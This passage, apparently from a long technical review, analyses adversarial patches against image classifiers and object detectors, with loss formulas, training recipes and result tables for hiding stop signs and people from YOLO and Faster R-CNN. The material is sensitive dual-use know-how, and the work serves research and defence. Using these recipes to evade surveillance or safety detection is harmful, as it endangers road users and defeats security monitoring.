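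They also estimated how large R has to be. For the target class to overtake the original one, the changes must outweigh the evidence for the original. Under simplifying assumptions about how well the vectors line up with the two classes, this requires the average change to be at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the average clean length. A pixel's influence fades quickly with distance, roughly along a bell curve, so the changes are concentrated around the patch and the peak has to be much higher than the average. For a ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the picture, they estimated a minimum R of 2.2, and 99.2% of the test pictures exceeded it.

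The effect is slight in the early layers, and later layers amplify it. At the ends of four successive stages of the network, the average ratio was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39.

A large norm could still be a side effect, so the more important evidence comes from an intervention. Yu and colleagues added a step throughout the network that shortens any vector longer than average to the average length. They then trained new patches against the network with this defence in place.

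| Network | Accuracy under attack, original | Accuracy under attack, with clipping | Accuracy on clean pictures, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.3% | 58.6% | 72.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.4% | 58.7% | 71.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 4.7% | 51.9% | 64.1% |

This is strong evidence that large feature values explain much of a patch's effect on networks that average their features. It may somewhat overstate their role, because clipping also shrinks the gradients used to train the patch, and an attack trained for longer might do better. The patches still lowered the clipped networks' accuracy by 12 to 14 points, so large values are probably not the whole explanation.

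### What the patterns contain

A large value has to come from something in the pattern, probably features the network learned to associate with the target. The fur, eyes and beaks in LaVAN's patches suggest this. A written word can have a similar effect without any optimization. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates how writing "tiger" on a photograph can push a CLIP model towards that label.

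In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) trained a patch to cover about a quarter of the box around each face. The only goal was to lower the scores of candidate boxes that closely matched the real face. The patches came to look like faces, even though resembling a face was not part of the goal. This happened whether training began from random noise, ordinary objects or a complex scene, and on several types of detector. The detectors reported the patches themselves as faces.

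The obvious control is a photograph of a real face in the same place. These are the results on the easiest part of the test set, at a confidence threshold of 99%:

| What covers part of the face | Real faces detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 54.9% |
| Photograph of a lemon, bottle, banana or parachute | 51.8% to 55.2% |
| Photograph of another face | 30.2% to 39.5% |
| Trained patch, face-like | 0% to 5.0% |
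| Trained patch, not face-like | 20.6% |

A face photograph hides more faces than a lemon does, so resemblance to a face seems to help. But it is far from sufficient, because the trained patches hide many more faces than the photographs do. It isn't necessary either. For the last row, Yang and colleagues also penalized high-scoring boxes on the patch, which removed both the resemblance and the false detections. Those patches were less effective than the face-like ones but still hid most of the faces that the detector would otherwise have found. It remains unclear why training a patch to hide faces makes it look like a face.

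A patch's appearance to people is a rough guide to what a network computes from it, and newer work examines the network's internal features instead. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) extracted recurring "concepts" from a ResNet-50's activity on reference pictures of each class. For a new picture, it blurred the pixels that most strongly activated the two most influential concepts of the predicted class. This restored the original label in 94% to 96% of successful attacks. The patches evidently activated concepts that the network already used for the class. But a region with very large activations would stand out in the concept maps whatever its content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of content from the effect of activation size. It also didn't test attacks adapted to the defence.

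Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied universal patches against models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Although they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity into separate features, on runs without any patch, some of its features switched on and off with the patch. In one model, the patch cut the success rate on robot tasks from 54.4% to 26.0%, and suppressing a single feature raised it to 32.4%. Constantly suppressing that feature with no patch present cut success to 35.2%, which suggests that the model needs the feature for normal work.

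The recovery is small, and some of it may be chance, since the same suppression with perfect knowledge of when the patch was present reached only 29.2%. If the feature matters at all, it probably accounts for only part of the attack's effect. Locating the cause is harder in vision transformers, where attention mixes information from the whole picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that a feature is often active in a different place from the one that causes it to activate.

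### Which explanations are compatible

The three explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process, so all of them could apply to a "deep net toaster". The pattern may consist of learned features, averaging lets a few extreme values decide the scores, and the single label leaves out whatever else the network found in the scene.

A detector can report a banana and a toaster together, so comparing detectors with classifiers shows what being limited to a single label adds to a patch's effect. Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would report a toaster patch as a toaster and that the patch would leave other objects alone. Lee and Kolter saw much the same with an earlier kind of patch, trained to be detected as an object. The detector often reported the patch with high confidence and still found the other objects. But when they trained a patch to raise the detector's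 overall error, mAP fell from 55.4% to 13.8% with the patch at random positions. Competition for a single label therefore can't be the only way a patch affects objects elsewhere in the picture.

Clipping comes closest to separating the effect of a feature vector's content from the effect of its strength. It shortens the vector but keeps its direction, so the mixture of features at that place stays the same. Clipping restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the right features are not enough by themselves. The toaster photograph fits this reading because it has the right content, presumably at ordinary strength. Yu and colleagues compared patched pictures only with clean ones, and a more direct test would compare the feature norms that the photograph and the patch produce when shown at the same size.

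## Why are object detectors harder to fool than classifiers?

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the toaster patch into a photograph and ran Faster R-CNN on it. The detector still found and correctly labelled every object in the scene, as Brown and colleagues had predicted. Brown and colleagues had also predicted that the detector would label the patch itself as a toaster, but this probably went untested because the DPatch detectors could output only 20 classes, and "toaster" was not one of them.

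One photograph is weak evidence, and the test used both a detector instead of a classifier and a network that Brown and colleagues had not trained the patch against. Even among classifiers, patches often fail on networks they were not trained against. But later tests also suggest that detectors are harder to fool, and their design gives several reasons to expect this.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of targets, since Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 regions per picture. That figure covers the whole picture, so it overstates the attacker's task. The number for a single object is smaller but still large.

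### Many boxes for every object

Faster R-CNN places nine boxes at each position, so its 20,000 boxes cover about 2,200 positions. An object that fills a tenth of the picture contains about 220 of these positions, so roughly 2,000 boxes are centred on it. YOLOv2 has 1,805 boxes in all, and about 180 of them are centred on the same object. Many of these boxes fit the object badly, but Wu and colleagues also put the number that overlap a typical object in the hundreds or thousands.

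The spare boxes matter because of non-maximum suppression. Suppose three boxes around a person score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81. Normally the detector keeps the first and discards the other two as duplicates. If a patch lowers the first score to 0.05, the detector keeps the 0.88 box instead and still reports the person, with a slightly different outline. To hide the person, the patch has to push all three scores below the confidence threshold. A classifier has no spare predictions because it computes only one set of class scores for the whole picture.

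The numbers quickly turn against the attacker. Suppose that any one of 100 boxes would be enough to report an object, and that a patch suppresses each box with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it suppresses all of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. On average five boxes survive, and the detector needs only one. To hide the object half the time, the patch would have to suppress each box with a probability of 99.3%.

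Real boxes don't fail independently, which is why hiding attacks can work at all. The network computes one set of features for the picture, and every box's score comes from those features. In YOLOv2, the five boxes in a grid cell share the same features, and the features of neighbouring cells depend largely on the same pixels. A patch that disrupts them can lower many scores together. The table shows how much this matters if each box still has a 95% chance of being suppressed:

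| How the 100 boxes fail | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% |
| In 20 groups of 5 | 36% |
| In 10 groups of 10 | 60% |
| All together | 95% |

Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's objectness scores for pictures of people, with and without a patch trained to lower the scores of all boxes. The patch suppressed the scores at the people's positions, so the boxes there tended to fail together. The toaster patch, by contrast, was optimized to add evidence for "toaster", and that objective does not include lowering the score of a box around a banana.

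The argument from spare boxes is strongest for older detectors. RT-DETR, a newer detector that Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, works without non-maximum suppression. It is trained to report each object once, so it may produce fewer high-scoring duplicates that could remain if a patch suppresses one box.

### Moving objects, loose boxes and context

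A classifier usually receives a picture in which the main object is large and roughly central, but a detector has to find the object anywhere in the frame and at many sizes. As a stop sign moves across the picture, different grid cells have to detect it, and an adversarial pattern that works in one cell may fail in the next. The first attempt by Eykholt and colleagues failed in this way.

Detectors also add variation by placing boxes imprecisely, as Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) point out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. At the usual minimum IoU of 0.5, a box of exactly the right size still counts as correct if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The pattern may therefore appear in many positions relative to the box when the detector assigns a label, and Lu and colleagues suspected that this disrupts the pattern.

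Detectors may also use an object's surroundings, which a sticker on the object does not change, though the evidence for this is thinner. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, found that YOLO detected ordinary stop signs in 30% of full photographs but in only 11% after they had cropped the pictures to the sign. They inferred that the background had been helping. But cropping also made the sign fill the whole frame, and the detector may handle such large objects badly. Reliance on context can also help an attacker, because if a box's score depends on pixels outside it, a patch can change the score without touching the object.

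### Hiding takes every box, a phantom takes one

The same arithmetic looks very different to an attacker who wants the detector to report something that isn't there. If sᵢ is the score of box i for the class in question and τ is the confidence threshold, then:

- a hiding attack succeeds if max sᵢ < τ over all the boxes that could report the object;
- a phantom attack succeeds if max sᵢ ≥ τ over any boxes where the object is absent.

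Eykholt and colleagues built this difference into their training objectives. To hide a stop sign, the program at each step lowered the highest "stop sign" score among all the boxes. To create a phantom, it first raised one box's objectness above 0.2 and then raised that box's "stop sign" probability. Once that probability exceeds 50%, its product with objectness exceeds the detector's threshold of 0.1, and the attacker can ignore every other box.

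If a patch has a 5% chance of lifting each of 100 independent boxes over the threshold, the chance that at least one crosses it is 99.4%, the complement of the 0.6% chance of hiding an object. Shared features weaken this advantage too. If the boxes rise in ten groups, the chance falls to 40%, and if they all rise together, it is 5%. Dependence between boxes therefore helps an attacker who wants to hide an object and hinders one who wants to create a phantom.

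None of this makes phantoms easier to create in practice, because the score of a box on a blank wall starts near zero and must rise a lot. In the experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, phantom attacks were less reliable than hiding attacks and more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement. But they had spent much less time on the phantom attack and trained it with fewer transformations, so their results don't settle which attack is harder.

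### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

In 2017 it was an open question whether a printed pattern could fool a detector at all. In July, Lu and colleagues, a group at the University of Illinois, argued in *NO Need to Worry* that a moving camera defeats such patterns. They used three standard methods to compute noise against YOLO for 100 photographs of stop signs, printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints. For the method that worked best at close range, YOLO's detection rates were:

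| Distance | Unaltered prints | Altered prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 65% | 29% |
| 1.5 metres | 28% | 27% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that an approaching car would read an altered sign correctly in most frames. The longer distance is a poor test, though, because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints there, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. They also computed the noise for single photographs, without training it to work at different distances.

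Evtimov, Eykholt and others then presented stop signs, altered with posters or stickers, that two road-sign classifiers misread from a range of distances and angles. In October, Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from that work. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need statistics. They thought the classifiers were easy to fool because they received a close crop of the sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which removed most of the effect of distance. They said nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

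Two answers came in December, one of them from the sceptics themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, trained patterns for the whole face of a stop sign directly against Faster R-CNN, using frames from many videos. When they inserted three such patterns digitally, the detector found the sign in 12 of 260 frames, compared with all 260 before. (Some of these frames had also served for training.)

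Printing the patterns removed most of their effect. For two of the patterns, Faster R-CNN detected the printed sign in 54% of frames, the same rate as for an ordinary sign nearby. Only the most extreme pattern clearly worked, with the altered sign detected in 37% of frames and the ordinary one in 74%. The comparison probably understates the attack's effect, because the altered signs were 30 inches wide and the ordinary ones 20, which should have made the altered signs easier to detect. Patterns confined to part of the sign worked only occasionally, even when inserted digitally, and patterns on part of a face never worked. Lu and colleagues concluded from the large changes needed to fool the detector that box prediction acts as a natural defence.

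The other answer came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, the group behind the altered signs. For *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), they put two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign, and in their video YOLO detected the sign only once the camera was close. The note gave no success rates, but the full 2018 paper reported that the stickers kept YOLOv2 from detecting the sign in 85% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor frames.

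The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Lu and colleagues had shown that fooling a classifier on neatly cropped signs is weak evidence that an attack will fool a detector, and Eykholt and colleagues accepted this when they redesigned their attack for detectors. The redesigned attack showed that detectors lose much of their protection when an attacker trains against one. Lu and colleagues may have failed with small stickers partly because of the detector they targeted, since Eykholt's stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames. But those stickers had been trained on YOLOv2, so transferring them to another model also lowered that rate.

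### Patches made for classifiers, tested on detectors in 2026

In April 2026, Kumar and Agarwal repeated the DPatch observation on a larger scale. They took the ten ready-made patches from their classifier tests and measured five detectors on pictures from COCO, a standard detection dataset. They then added image noise to the patched pictures. The table gives the mAP in each case:

| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
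|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLO11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

With the patches alone, each detector lost 8% to 9% of its mAP. The same patches lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, a loss of about a quarter, although they had not been trained on that network either. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two kinds of model, and the detectors held up better. The comparison is rough, because accuracy and mAP measure different things and the pictures came from different datasets.

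Even the small drop in mAP may have little to do with the patches' patterns. Kumar and Agarwal did not test a plain square of the same size, which would also lower the mAP by covering parts of objects. The results are therefore compatible with the patches having no adversarial effect on detectors.

The much larger drop with noise has a similar problem, because the detector tests include no images with noise alone. The patch lowers Faster R-CNN's score by 3.26 points, and the patch and noise together lower it by 15.99. If noise alone lowered the score to about 24, the combined drop would equal the sum of the two separate drops. Only a higher noise-only score would suggest that noise and patch reinforce each other.

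Other experiments show that noise alone can greatly lower a detector's score. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone on damaged COCO pictures without any patch. Its score fell from 36.3 to 18.2, lower than Kumar and Agarwal's result for patch and noise together. But 18.2 is an average over 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and snow, at five strengths, so it can't directly replace the missing control. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), a study of detectors that accept written class names, one score fell from 28.2 under the weakest Gaussian noise to 2.1 under the strongest, with no other damage applied.

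Kumar and Agarwal used the second of five noise strengths in their classifier tests. If they used the same setting for detectors, the noise was substantial. Becker and colleagues' measurements of standard Gaussian noise at that strength on COCO pictures correspond to a typical change of about 29 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. They also found that the same setting can cause barely measurable damage in one software package and severe damage in another, so a control would have to use exactly the same noise.

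The evidence that noise helps a patch is better for classifiers. On ResNet-50, the patches produced their intended label in 7% of trials without noise and in 28% to 30% with it, depending on the type of noise. Noise alone would rarely produce one chosen label out of 1,000, so most of the increase must come from the patch and noise acting together. A comparable test on detectors would count how often they report the patch's target class, which mAP doesn't measure.

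## How does a patch on an object make a detector miss it?

To hide a stop sign from YOLOv2, Eykholt and colleagues trained their pattern to minimize the highest "stop sign" probability anywhere in the detector's output:

J = max P(s, b, "stop sign"), over all grid cells s and all boxes b

Once J is below the confidence threshold, no box can report a stop sign.

In the earlier example of boxes that score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81, the first training steps lower the 0.92. When it drops below 0.88, the second box becomes the maximum, and the next steps lower that one. Minimizing the average score would be riskier. If nine boxes score 0 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.09, but the detector still reports the sign. (Wu and colleagues instead penalized every box that scored above a fixed level.)

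The poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The two stickers hid it in 85.0% and 63.5%. Each video began 30 feet away and ended when the sign had left the picture. Towards the end, as the stickers moved out of view, YOLOv2 often detected the sign again. This didn't happen with the poster, probably because some of its pattern was visible for as long as the sign was. Eykholt and colleagues gave no figures for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so YOLOv2 might have missed the sign in some of these frames even without the poster or stickers.

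### ShapeShifter

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN, whose first network proposes regions and whose second network classifies them. They left the proposals alone and tried to change the class of every one:

minimize (1/m) Σ L(rᵢ, target) + c · ‖altered sign − ordinary sign‖²

Here r₁ to rₘ are the proposed regions, and L is small when the second network assigns a region to the target class. A larger weight c keeps the altered sign closer to an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues averaged L over random backgrounds, positions and sizes, and changed only the red part of the sign so people could still read the lettering.

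The detector discards most of its proposed regions before classifying the rest, and backpropagation can't pass through that step. At each training iteration, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the network that proposes regions, treated the remaining regions as fixed, and computed the gradient only through the network that classifies them.

This is a mislabeling attack by design. One pattern aimed at "person", one at "sports ball" and one at any wrong label. But when Chen and colleagues drove towards the printed signs in a parking lot, the detector usually reported nothing at all:

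| Pattern aimed at | Frames | Stop sign reported | Wrong object reported | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector found an ordinary stop sign standing beside the altered one in every frame, so distance and lighting can't fully explain the misses. But each pattern was tested on only one slow drive, and frames from the same drive are far from independent trials. Apparently it was easier to suppress the "stop sign" detection than to raise another class above the 30% threshold.

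The pattern also had to change the sign's appearance substantially. In photographs from 15 indoor positions, the "person" pattern kept the detector from labeling the sign correctly in 14. A fainter version, which looked more like an ordinary sign, did so in only two.

An attacker can also target the first network. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack on Faster R-CNN that combines losses on the region proposals, the classes and the box positions.

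### From stop signs to people

Stop signs are an easy target because they all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people instead, using a printed square about 40 cm wide. People are harder to hide because they differ in clothing, skin colour, size and pose, may face towards or away from the camera, and appear in all kinds of places. They also have no fixed spot for a patch, so an attacker can't work out exactly where it will lie, as they can with a sticker on a sign. The square also leaves the head, arms and legs in view, whereas a poster can cover an entire sign.

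Thys and colleagues dealt with this variety by training on photographs of many different people from the INRIA pedestrian dataset. They first ran YOLOv2 on the photographs to find the people, so they did not have to label them by hand. They then followed the usual training loop, pasting the current patch onto the centre of each detected person while randomly varying its size, brightness and contrast, adding random noise, and rotating it randomly by up to 20 degrees.

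They avoided the larger COCO dataset because it labels even a lone hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place for the patch.

The loss has three parts:

L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. L_nps penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce, and L_tv penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights of these two penalties are α and β.

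### Objectness or class?

YOLOv2 scores a box by multiplying its objectness by its class probability, so an attacker can reduce the score by lowering either factor. Thys and colleagues trained separate patches to lower objectness, class probability, and their product, then counted how many people the detector still found in the INRIA test images at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | People still detected |
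|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Trained to lower the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Trained to lower objectness × "person" probability | 39.3% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The first figure is 100% because YOLOv2's own detections on the unpatched pictures counted as the correct answers. The noise patch, which served as the control, hid about 13% of people by covering part of the body. Compared with the control, the objectness patch hid 61 percentage points more, and the class patch hid less than 10 points more.

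Thys and colleagues don't explain why the class patch did so badly, but it may be because YOLOv2's class probabilities for each box add up to 100%. If a box has an objectness of 0.9, its "person" probability must fall below about 44% to bring the product of the two under 0.4, so the other classes together must reach about 56%. The patch therefore has to make other classes more likely while the head and legs still look like a person's, whereas it can lower objectness without raising any other score.

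The same arithmetic explains why these patches often make the detector report another class. Thys and colleagues found that minimizing the class score tended to change the label from "person" to some other COCO class. One patch, trained to minimize the product of the objectness and class scores, resembled a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" score seemed to outweigh "person". Such a patch is partly a mislabeling attack, since the detector may still draw a box around the person. It also transfers less well to detectors that weren't trained on the other class.

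Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. The patch seemed to work quite well when held in the right position, but the researchers gave no success rate.

### Smooth patterns and printable colours

The smoothness term is called total variation. If p(i, j) is the value of the pixel in column i and row j, it is

L_tv = Σ √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each pixel of a black-and-white checkerboard with one-pixel squares adds about 1.41 to the penalty. In a gradual fade from black to white across 300 pixels, each pixel adds only about 0.003. A camera also reproduces the fade better, because from a distance several patch pixels merge into one camera pixel and the checkerboard turns a uniform grey.

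Eykholt and colleagues first penalized only the overall size of the change to their stop signs, which produced pixelated patterns that worked less well from farther away. Replacing that penalty with one on total variation extended the attack's range.

The printability term, which Thys and colleagues took from Sharif and colleagues, compares each patch pixel p with a list C of colours that the printer can produce:

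L_nps = Σ min |p − c|, with c the nearest colour in C

A pixel of exactly printable colour adds nothing. Any other pixel adds its distance from the nearest printable colour.

Neither the total variation term nor the printability term should make a patch more effective in a purely digital test. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) trained patches against YOLOv2 with and without total variation and found a negligible difference in digital tests. But the printability term, which constrains colour, seemed to help. The patch by Thys and colleagues lowered AP from 100% to 25.0%, while a version trained without the printability term lowered it only to 44.6%. Bagley and colleagues compared just one patch of each kind, so this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

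Bagley and colleagues also tried another way to get coarse patterns. During training, they repeatedly grouped the patch's pixels into regions of similar colour and gave each region its average colour, so that resizing would destroy less of the pattern. The better of their two main patches lowered AP to 16.3%, compared with 92.2% for a random patch. Grouping the pixels only after training gave an AP of 30.6%. The patches needed about 1,000 regions to work well. Because they tried many settings, part of the lead over a single earlier patch may come from choosing the best result.

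The physical test used patches shown on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, with a black screen and random noise as controls. The new patches lowered the detection score more than the older patch at most distances between 2 and 9 metres, but the results were erratic. With real people, both kinds of patch failed in most cases where the wearer had turned or moved to the side.

### When part of the patch is hidden

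The losses described so far depend only on the detector's final output. *Seeing isn't Believing* adds a term that also disturbs the features in some hidden layers, so that less information about the object reaches later layers.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, designed patches to withstand being partly covered. They noticed that covering a small part of a patch can ruin the attack, and attributed this to "self-coupling". Ordinary training optimizes all parts of the patch together, so no part has to work without the rest.

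Their remedy is to erase random parts of the patch during training. The program divides the patch into a grid and removes each block with a set probability. The grid starts at 2 by 2 and grows to 6 by 6, and for each grid the probability rises from 20% to 50%. The program also shifts the grid at random, so the borders don't always fall in the same place. It lets the person's clothing show through where a block is missing, because a black square might itself affect the detector.

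Cheng and colleagues tested the patches on YOLOv2 and the INRIA pictures, with random rotation, noise and lighting. The table gives the AP, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Share of the patch hidden | Random noise | Thys and colleagues | DePatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 32.9% | 20.1% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 51.5% | 22.4% |
| 20% | 95.9% | 60.2% | 27.7% |
| 30% | 95.5% | 74.7% | 45.9% |

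Hiding a tenth of the older patch removed 29% of its effect, while hiding a tenth of DePatch removed about 3%, with both effects measured relative to the noise control. This supports the idea of self-coupling, but erasing blocks doesn't account for the whole improvement. Cheng and colleagues also changed the loss so that each step targets the box with the best combination of objectness and overlap with the real person. Without that change, the AP with a tenth of the patch hidden was 31.4%.

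They then attached printed posters to T-shirts and filmed three people indoors and outdoors, sometimes with their hands over the poster. Averaged over all conditions, DePatch succeeded in 80% of frames and the patch by Thys and colleagues in 13%. With both hands over the poster, the rates were 81% and 0%.

These rates overstate how often DePatch hid a person from the detector. A frame counted as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.5 or if its box overlapped the person too little. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their patch sometimes makes the detector report a person in the wrong position. A security camera that raises an alarm for any detected person would still do so in those frames.

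### Hiding patches on newer YOLO versions

Minimizing the objectness score worked best against YOLOv2, but newer YOLO versions no longer compute one. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) instead attacked YOLOv10 by lowering its raw "person" scores. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also uses class scores, minimizing the highest one in the picture.

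This need not cause the problem that Thys and colleagues had with class scores, because YOLOv10 converts each class's raw score to a confidence separately. The "person" confidence can therefore fall without another class's confidence rising. In that respect, a class confidence in YOLOv10 behaves more like the old objectness score.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report the largest effects on recent versions. For a non-human target, *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) gives results on the older YOLOv5, with a random patch as a control. All the figures below are AP in digital tests:

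| Detector | Object | No patch | Control patch | Hiding patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-S | Ships | 99.0% | 88.3% (random) | 38.5% |
| YOLOv8 | People | 100% | Not reported | 7.4% |
| YOLOv9 | People | 100% | Not reported | 7.0% |
| YOLOv10 | People, about half with a patch | 59% | 52% (plain grey) | 36% at the lowest |

The results for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 lack a control, but covering the body probably explains little of the drop in AP. Bagley and colleagues' random patch left the AP for people between 86% and 97% on five versions of YOLOv5, also in INRIA pictures. Unless Yan and colleagues used much larger patches, most of the drop must come from the pattern. Patches made with Thys and colleagues' method also still worked, lowering the AP to about 16% on both detectors.

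Yan and colleagues attribute their advantage to a loss with three attacking terms. The first lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, the second moves those boxes away from the real person, and the third is meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression. Removing any of them weakened the attack on YOLOv5. But the explanation for the third term is doubtful. The term penalizes overlap between high-scoring boxes, and boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive non-maximum suppression. That step always keeps the highest-scoring box, so it can't hide a person by itself. The third term may instead help because it also falls when the boxes' confidence falls. As with DePatch, a box in the wrong place lowers the AP even though the detector still reports a person.

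The YOLOv10 result looks much weaker, partly because the test was harder. Bayer and colleagues gave each person only a 50% chance of carrying a patch and made the patch half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. Even if every patch hid its wearer completely, the detector would still find most of the others, so patches that affected only their wearers could lower the AP by at most about 22 points, from the grey control's 52% to about 30%. The largest drop in their simplest experiment was 16 points, and the average was 10. That average includes detectors with adversarial training and patches made for a different version of the detector, so it probably understates a patch's effect on the unprotected YOLOv10 it was made for.

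## Can a patch hide objects it does not touch?

A patch worn on a person's chest can hide at most that person. Liu and colleagues designed DPatch to hide every object in the scene. It is a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, usually well away from any object. A patch that affects objects it does not touch is called a remote patch.

### Training the patch as the only object

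Normal training compares a detector's output with a list of labelled boxes, one for each object. Liu and colleagues replaced each picture's list with a single box around the patch, labelled with a class they chose, such as "tv", so the real objects had no labels. They then kept the detector's parameters fixed and changed the patch's pixels to lower the detector's ordinary loss on these false labels.

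The false labels imply that the patch is a television and that the rest of the picture is empty. A patch that fits them perfectly would draw all the high-scoring boxes to itself. Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they mapped the boxes. YOLO's boxes normally spread over the whole grid, but with the patch they gathered in the two cells at its corner. Faster R-CNN's region proposals also moved to the patch.

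These are the mAP values they list for the PASCAL VOC 2007 test pictures, in percent:

| Detector | No patch | Untargeted DPatch | Targeted DPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 75.10 | 2.90 | 0.98 |
| YOLO | 65.70 | 0.00 | 1.85 |

The values near zero are inexact, but they still show that the detectors had practically stopped working. The paper's text gives 0 for the untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN, while the table gives 2.90. The table's 0.00 for YOLO is also wrong, because the 20 class values in the same row average 3.4. Seven of those classes score 9.1%, or one eleventh. The usual scoring for this dataset averages precision at 11 levels of recall, so a class gets one eleventh if the top-ranked box is correct and the detector finds almost nothing else.

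The choice of target class made a much larger difference. The mAP of 0.98 comes from a patch with "tv" as its target class, and a "cow" patch lowered mAP further, to 0.38. With the same amount of training, a "bike" patch lowered it only to 24.72 and a "boat" patch to 33.50.

The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of the untargeted attack. The formula maximizes the loss on the real objects, but the training description again uses the patch's own box, with 0 as the class label. The attack in the formula later proved much stronger.

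### Colours that no picture can have

Lee and Kolter found what they call a substantial flaw in DPatch: its training never clipped the pixels to valid colours. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with COCO pictures, with and without clipping, and compared it with a simpler method of their own:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(∇J))

J is the detector's loss on the real objects, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, and α is the step size. DPatch lowers the loss on false labels, whereas this method raises the loss on the true ones. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in percent:

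| Attack | Any pixel values | Valid colours |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.2 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The two columns differ in more than clipping. In the tests without clipping, the patch stayed in the top left corner at a fixed size. In the tests with valid colours, it appeared at random places and sizes, with small rotations and changes of brightness. This harder task must account for some of DPatch's decline between the columns. The comparison within the right-hand column is fair because both attacks were tested under the same conditions.

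A randomly placed patch also covers parts of objects, which can itself reduce detections. Lee and Kolter describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image, but they don't give the random image's mAP. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, ran a similar attack on YOLOv3 with a better control, the same picture with a white square in the patch's place. Compared with that control, their best patch removed 73.5% of detections on average, which is too large a loss for covering to explain.

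Lee and Kolter conclude that mAP drops from 55.4 to single digits, but those figures come from different confidence thresholds. The attack lowers mAP from 55.4 to 13.8 at a threshold of 0.001, and from 40.9 to 7.2 at a threshold of 0.5.

### Why DPatch's loss is easy to satisfy

A patch can do well on DPatch's loss while hiding nothing. For example, suppose a detector has a 3 by 3 grid of cells and predicts one box per cell. The patch is in the top left cell, a dog is in the centre and a bicycle is in the bottom right. At first the detector gives the cells with the dog and the bicycle an objectness of 0.9 and every other cell 0.

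In a simplified version of YOLO's loss, a cell with a labelled object can add up to 3 points, one each for errors in objectness, class and box position. A cell labelled empty has no correct class or box, so it adds only the square of its objectness, at half weight. The two attacks then score the possible outcomes as follows:

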